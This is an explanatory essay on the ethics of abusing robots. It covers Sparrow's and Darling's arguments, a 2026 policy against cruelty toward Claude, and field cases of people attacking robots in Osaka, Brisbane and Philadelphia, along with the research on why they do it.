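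Sparrow thinks critics of robot abuse should stop relying on what he calls the "cruel habits" argument because the evidence is so disputed. Half the audience already believes it, and the rest won't be persuaded. He prefers to ask what the abuse expresses when it happens, regardless of its later effects.

Sparrow offers several imaginary cases. In one, a man enraged at a realistic robot dog beats it with a baseball bat while it cowers and cries, until it stops working. In another, a man who owns two robot butlers is polite to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. In the Monash Lens article, someone finds an ex-partner laughing while beating a robot made in that person's image. Sparrow expects most people to find something wrong in these cases even if nobody else ever gets hurt. He explains this through virtue ethics, arguing that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing"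 a robot, so the enjoyment is itself a vice.

Sparrow's account avoids predicting future behavior, but it requires judging people's motives, which is difficult. Participants in the robot experiments often giggled while hurting the machines, but many seem to have been embarrassed rather than delighted. The Boston Dynamics employees had a practical reason to kick Spot, and they may have been smiling because the robot stayed upright. The account is much more persuasive about the man with two butlers, whose pattern of behavior is hard to explain innocently.

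Sparrow also thinks that being kind to a robot is no virtue. He argues that failed attempts to do harm still count heavily against a person, but that being good requires some understanding of how the world works, and patting a robot dog benefits nobody. Darling seems to disagree, writing that when people refuse to hit a baby dinosaur robot, she sees people "whose first instinct is to be kind."

Early on, though, her view of cruelty sounded rather like Sparrow's. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, took notes on a talk in which she described a woman who had no problem with torturing a robot and wondered whether that made her a bad person. By his account, Darling said yes. That is a harsh judgment of someone who may simply have been thinking clearly about machines, and it is bolder than anything Darling said to Fridman. At the same event, Tim Davies of Harvard's Berkman Center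 suggested that her argument was about character, whereas the law generally prohibits things because of their consequences.

### Should the law protect robots?

Darling proposes limited legal protections for robots, modeled on animal abuse laws, which restrict what owners may do even to their own animals. She argues that protection might discourage behavior that spreads to living things, and that the public might simply want it. She notes that Americans oppose slaughtering horses but not cows, and that few people cared about whales until they heard recordings of whale song. If laws follow affection in this way, robots could gain protection even if no one ever settles whether violence toward them desensitizes people. In her book, she says she wants evidence to guide the rules but suspects that, "in some ways, it's futile."

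Flattery calls Darling the best-known defender of giving robots rights for people's sake, which makes her sound surer than she is. In 2012 she wrote that the question was "by no means simple", because protection would limit property rights and could discourage robotics research. In extracts from her paper in *Silicon Rights* (barnoldlaw, 2012), she adds that companies might exploit people's emotional bonds with robots, and that a change in the law could speed up the sale of such machines.

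A law would also have to define a social robot. Darling suggested an embodied object with some autonomous behavior that is "specifically designed to socially interact with humans", but acknowledged that this would exclude the military robots that soldiers love. The definition would probably also exclude Spot, which Boston Dynamics built to walk over rough ground rather than to be a companion.

Two scholars of robot law, Neil Richards and William Smart, distrust this approach. As Darling summarized their view to Lalji, they argue that if people treat robots as something other than tools, the idea will carry over into regulation. She replied that the law might reasonably reflect people's attachment to some robots, but that soldiers should treat a bomb-disposal robot strictly as a tool. Flattery nevertheless lists Richards and Smart among those who defend protecting robots for people's sake,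 at least to some extent. The two positions are compatible because a law can protect an object without treating it as more than an object, as laws against demolishing historic houses do.

Flattery defends the indirect argument against most objections but adds one of his own. If abusing lifelike robots endangers people, anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to make fewer such robots. Making fewer would also be simpler than policing what owners do to robots at home.

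In October 2026 the chatbot developer Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists the rule alongside bans on bullying people and glorifying animal cruelty, without giving a reason there. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases with "no discernible purpose". One possible reason for it is concern for the model. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, notes that when Anthropic let some models end conversations in 2025, it described this as exploratory work on "potential model welfare". Elon Musk defended the new ban on similar grounds, saying that cruelty to something that believes it is in pain is not acceptable. Another possible reason is concern for the user,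 which would apply even if Claude feels nothing. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, insists that AI cannot feel pain but thinks that constantly abusing a machine could change how he treats people. This is the desensitization argument, and like Sharkey's prediction about Spot, it needs evidence. Darling's point about physical presence doesn't support it here, because people usually use chatbots on a screen.

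## Attacks on robots in public places

People in the laboratory experiments hit robots because an experimenter told them to, so the results may partly reflect obedience. In shopping malls and on sidewalks, people have attacked robots without any prompting, but observers often have to guess at their motives.

### Children in an Osaka shopping mall

Researchers in Japan asked some children why they had attacked a robot. A team from ATR Intelligent Robotics and Communication Laboratories and three universities sent a remotely operated talking robot called Robovie 2 around a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone stood in its way, the robot politely asked them to step aside. If they didn't, it went in the opposite direction.

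Darling wrote about the team's two papers in the August 2015 IEEE Spectrum article "Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System". Unsupervised groups of children deliberately blocked the robot, and often went on to punch, kick and shake it. They also insulted it, with one child calling it "idiot" eight times. A couple of times, a child hit it on the head with a bottle. Darling treated much of this humorously and called the children "horrible little brats".

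The researchers found that the abuse happened mainly when children were in groups and no adults were near. They built a statistical model of this pattern and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could leave before trouble started. It worked in three steps:

1. When the robot met someone, it registered how long the interaction had lasted, how many pedestrians were around, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 meters (about 4 feet 7 inches).
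2. From these it calculated the probability of abuse.
3. If the probability was high, it changed course toward a taller person or a more crowded area.

Height is a crude substitute for age, since a tall eleven-year-old would count as an adult. Even so, the method reduced abuse when the team tried it in the mall. Darling explains that an adult is then there to intervene. Children may also behave better when adults can see them, which would suggest they knew adults would object.

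Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that a robot has to interrupt its work to escape. Brščić and Kanda had worked on the original escape method.

### What the children said

Over 13 days, the researchers interviewed 23 children aged 5 to 9 who had seriously abused the robot, including by physical contact. Seventeen (74 percent) described the robot as human-like and three (13 percent) as machine-like. Most said they had abused it because they were curious about its reactions or because they enjoyed doing so.

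Darling reports that half of the children believed their behavior was "stressful or painful" for the robot. The researchers later described this result more cautiously, writing that about half thought the robot could perceive the abuse. A child can think a robot notices a kick without thinking that the kick hurts.

Darling concluded that most of the children saw the robot as lifelike and abused it anyway. She found this "a little disturbing" but thought it fitted some research on children who abuse animals, and suggested that people may learn empathy as they get older. She added that adults seem reluctant to abuse robots that respond in a lifelike way, based on laboratory work like her own, in which more empathic adults hesitated longer before striking a toy.

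The interviews suggest that lifelikeness does not always restrain violence and might encourage it in some people. People at Darling's workshop refused to hit robotic dinosaurs that squirmed and whimpered. But a child who kicks a robot to see what it will do has more reason to kick one that reacts, because an unresponsive object such as a trash can would soon get boring.

Age can't be the whole explanation. The children who worried about hurting a Furby on Radiolab were about seven or eight, well within the age range of the children in the mall. But they were taking part in a radio program run by adults, whereas the mall children were often with friends and without an adult.

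Other children seem to strongly influence whether a child abuses a robot. In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) identified four stages by studying nine children who had committed serious abuse: approaching the robot, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They checked this pattern in 12 hours of observations covering 522 children, and in another 40 hours covering 363 children who had physically abused the robot. Children were more likely to approach if others were already there, and more likely to start mild or physical abuse if another child was doing the same. Escalation to severe abuse was associated with joint action and encouragement.

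These are correlations, and rough children may just have rough friends. Copying is still a plausible explanation, and it could happen within a few minutes. It doesn't require desensitization, because a child can join in to impress a friend without coming to feel less for the robot.

The interviews provide limited evidence. With 23 children, one changed answer moves a percentage by more than four points. "Human-like" might mean that the robot has feelings, or only that it has a head and talks. The biggest problem is that the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. If the children who left it alone would also have called it human-like, the 74 percent figure doesn't help explain why some children hit it. The interviews do show that seeing a robot as human-like doesn't reliably prevent a child from hitting it.

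Nishiwaki and colleagues write that earlier attempts to discourage abuse by having robots provoke pity, or use polite or emotional words, did not seem to work well, so they tried anger instead. Their robot had an anger score from 0 to 100, which rose by two points for every second that someone obstructed it and fell by half a point for every second that nobody did. The robot showed mild anger at 65 and strong anger at 95, so a child had to block it continuously for about 48 seconds to trigger strong anger.

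The researchers tested three kinds of robot anger on children in a laboratory. In the "furious" version, the robot turned from side to side, swung an arm and said things like "Get out of the way, now!" in a loud, high voice. Children obstructed the furious robot less often, but quiet anger and scolding did not reduce obstruction. Lifelike behavior can therefore restrain children, though perhaps by startling them rather than by making them feel sorry for the robot. The experiment tested children one at a time, and a group of friends might find a furious robot funny.

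### hitchBOT

David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller created hitchBOT, a Canadian hitchhiking robot. It could not walk, so it depended on strangers to carry it. It crossed Canada and parts of Europe, but in August 2015, soon after it set out across the United States, someone destroyed it in Philadelphia.

The attackers were apparently adults, according to Darling. Doubts arose about a surveillance video that supposedly showed the attack, and the motive remains unknown.

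Küster and colleagues quote Darling as saying she was "a little surprised that it took this long for something bad to happen". The public response surprised her more. The attack made international headlines, thousands of people expressed sympathy, and some apologized to the robot on Twitter. As with Spot, the violence upset people who had only seen or read about it.

In her 2015 IEEE Spectrum article, Darling saw this response as a hopeful sign, if people's actions toward robots reflect their empathy. The thousands of miles that hitchBOT had already traveled are better evidence of kindness than sympathetic tweets, because helping it took more effort than posting. Those who helped are still not a fair sample of the public, since anyone who disliked the idea could drive past.

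Some of the affection for hitchBOT has lasted. In 2025 the Elfreth's Alley Museum, on a historic street in Philadelphia, marked ten years since the robot's visit with an event that drew about 550 people. The museum commemorated hitchBOT again in 2026 (Kariuki, 2026, *Elfreth’s Alley Museum celebrates hitchBOT again*).

### A robot dog in Brisbane

In January 2023, a young woman on a night out in Brisbane, Australia, kicked a robot dog called Stampy hard in the head as it trotted toward her. Sparrow opened *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* with this incident. He suggested that many people feel like lashing out at "intelligent" technologies that frustrate them. He added that hostility to robots in shared spaces might even be a sign of a healthy democracy, because governments increasingly use such machines for spying and policing.

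Sparrow gives no evidence that this was her reason, though it may be a good one for disliking robot dogs. She might have been frightened, drunk or showing off. Yamada and colleagues cite two other cases in which alcohol played a part. Police arrested a drunk man for kicking a SoftBank robot in Japan in 2015 and another for knocking over a security robot in California in 2017.

### Delivery robots in Philadelphia

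More robots arrived in Philadelphia on March 10, 2026, when Uber Eats began delivering food there with four-wheeled machines from Avride. *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026) describes them as just under three feet tall, with animated eyes and a small flag.

Trouble with Uber's delivery robots in Philadelphia started within days of their launch. A video from mid-March shows one man making what 6abc's *Center City Philadelphia puts Uber's delivery bot to the test* (2026) called "a playful kicking motion" behind a robot while another man sits on top of it. Someone also wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on a robot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a late-night pedestrian kicked one over 18 days after the launch, within sight of a passing karaoke trolley. Chebanenko (2026), in *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*, adds that the two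 people responsible eventually set it back on its wheels. This doesn't look like settled hatred of robots, though the two may just have felt guilty once it was lying there.

In *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia*, Byrne (2026) reports that Philip Dames, a roboticist at the city's Temple University, saw "the whole spectrum" of reactions, but that most people barely gave the robots a second glance. Pennsylvania's transportation department estimated that eight robots were operating before an expansion in June, and Avride said in May that its robots averaged ten trips a day each. At that rate, they would have made about 1,400 trips in the first 18 days. They may have made fewer trips at first, and the press won't have heard about every kick, but few trips probably involved violence.

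The animated eyes don't seem to have offered much protection. Lindsay Ouellette, who wrote her doctoral dissertation at Temple on robot abuse, told Billy Penn (2026) that humanizing robots "doesn't actually act as a protective factor". That fits the Osaka interviews but seems to conflict with the Dutch tests, in which most people chose a boring task over shaking a robot that made pitiful sounds. The results may differ because a face matters less than a reaction to being hurt. Avride's robots usually stop and wait when someone interferes with them, so a person who kicks one gets no whimper or struggle.

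The artist Madison Polidoro has since built a friendlier robot for Philadelphia. It is pink, with blond hair and a lolling tongue, but if Ouellette is right, its looks alone won't protect it from attack.

### Curiosity, protest and testing

According to Sauertieg, in *Philadelphians Are Yet Again Beating Up Robots*, Avride said people commonly "test" a new robot, for instance by stepping in front of it. In a statement Fox News carried, the company added that people usually satisfy their curiosity within a minute or so, and that it does not condone intentional damage. Curiosity is a convenient explanation for a company that wants more robots on sidewalks, but many of the children in Osaka also gave it as their reason.

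Others see resentment in the attacks. In Penn State SSRI's *Daryl Cameron video on human empathy and robots*, Penn State psychologist Daryl Cameron connects the Philadelphia attacks with worries about AI taking jobs. Dames told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in May that wariness toward new technology is nothing new. Both explanations are reasonable, but we can't use either to determine why a particular person kicked a robot.

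On October 14, 2026, police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired University of Pennsylvania professor, for blocking a delivery robot. She had made a habit of it and says she will do it again, according to Sottile's *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (2026). She says she was protesting against automation and job losses, and she considers her protests protected speech, according to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026). Because robot abuse includes obstruction, the term covers Marvin as well as the child with the bottle. She objected to the company's use of robots, and nothing suggests that she wanted to hurt anything.

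Cruelty would mean wanting the robot to suffer, or enjoying the thought that it did. The closest evidence comes from Osaka, where some children enjoyed the abuse and some thought the robot felt it, but the percentages don't show how many children were in both groups.

Avride's word "test" could also describe what Boston Dynamics employees did when they kicked Spot, and a child who blocks a robot to see how it responds is asking roughly the same question as the engineers. But the engineers were kicking their own company's machine and could use what they learned to improve it, while someone who topples a delivery robot leaves the owner to deal with the damage.

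A person's reasons for kicking a robot matter a lot to Sparrow, who judges robot abuse by what it expresses. They may matter less for desensitization. If kicking robots desensitizes people whatever their reasons, an engineer who does it every week would be more at risk than a drunk who does it once.

None of these cases shows whether the attackers went on to treat people or animals worse. The Osaka researchers asked children about what they had just done to a robot, but not about how they behaved at home in the following months. Because children who punch robots may already have been rougher than others, researchers would need to know how they behaved both before and after they met the robot, and to follow similar children who had left it alone.
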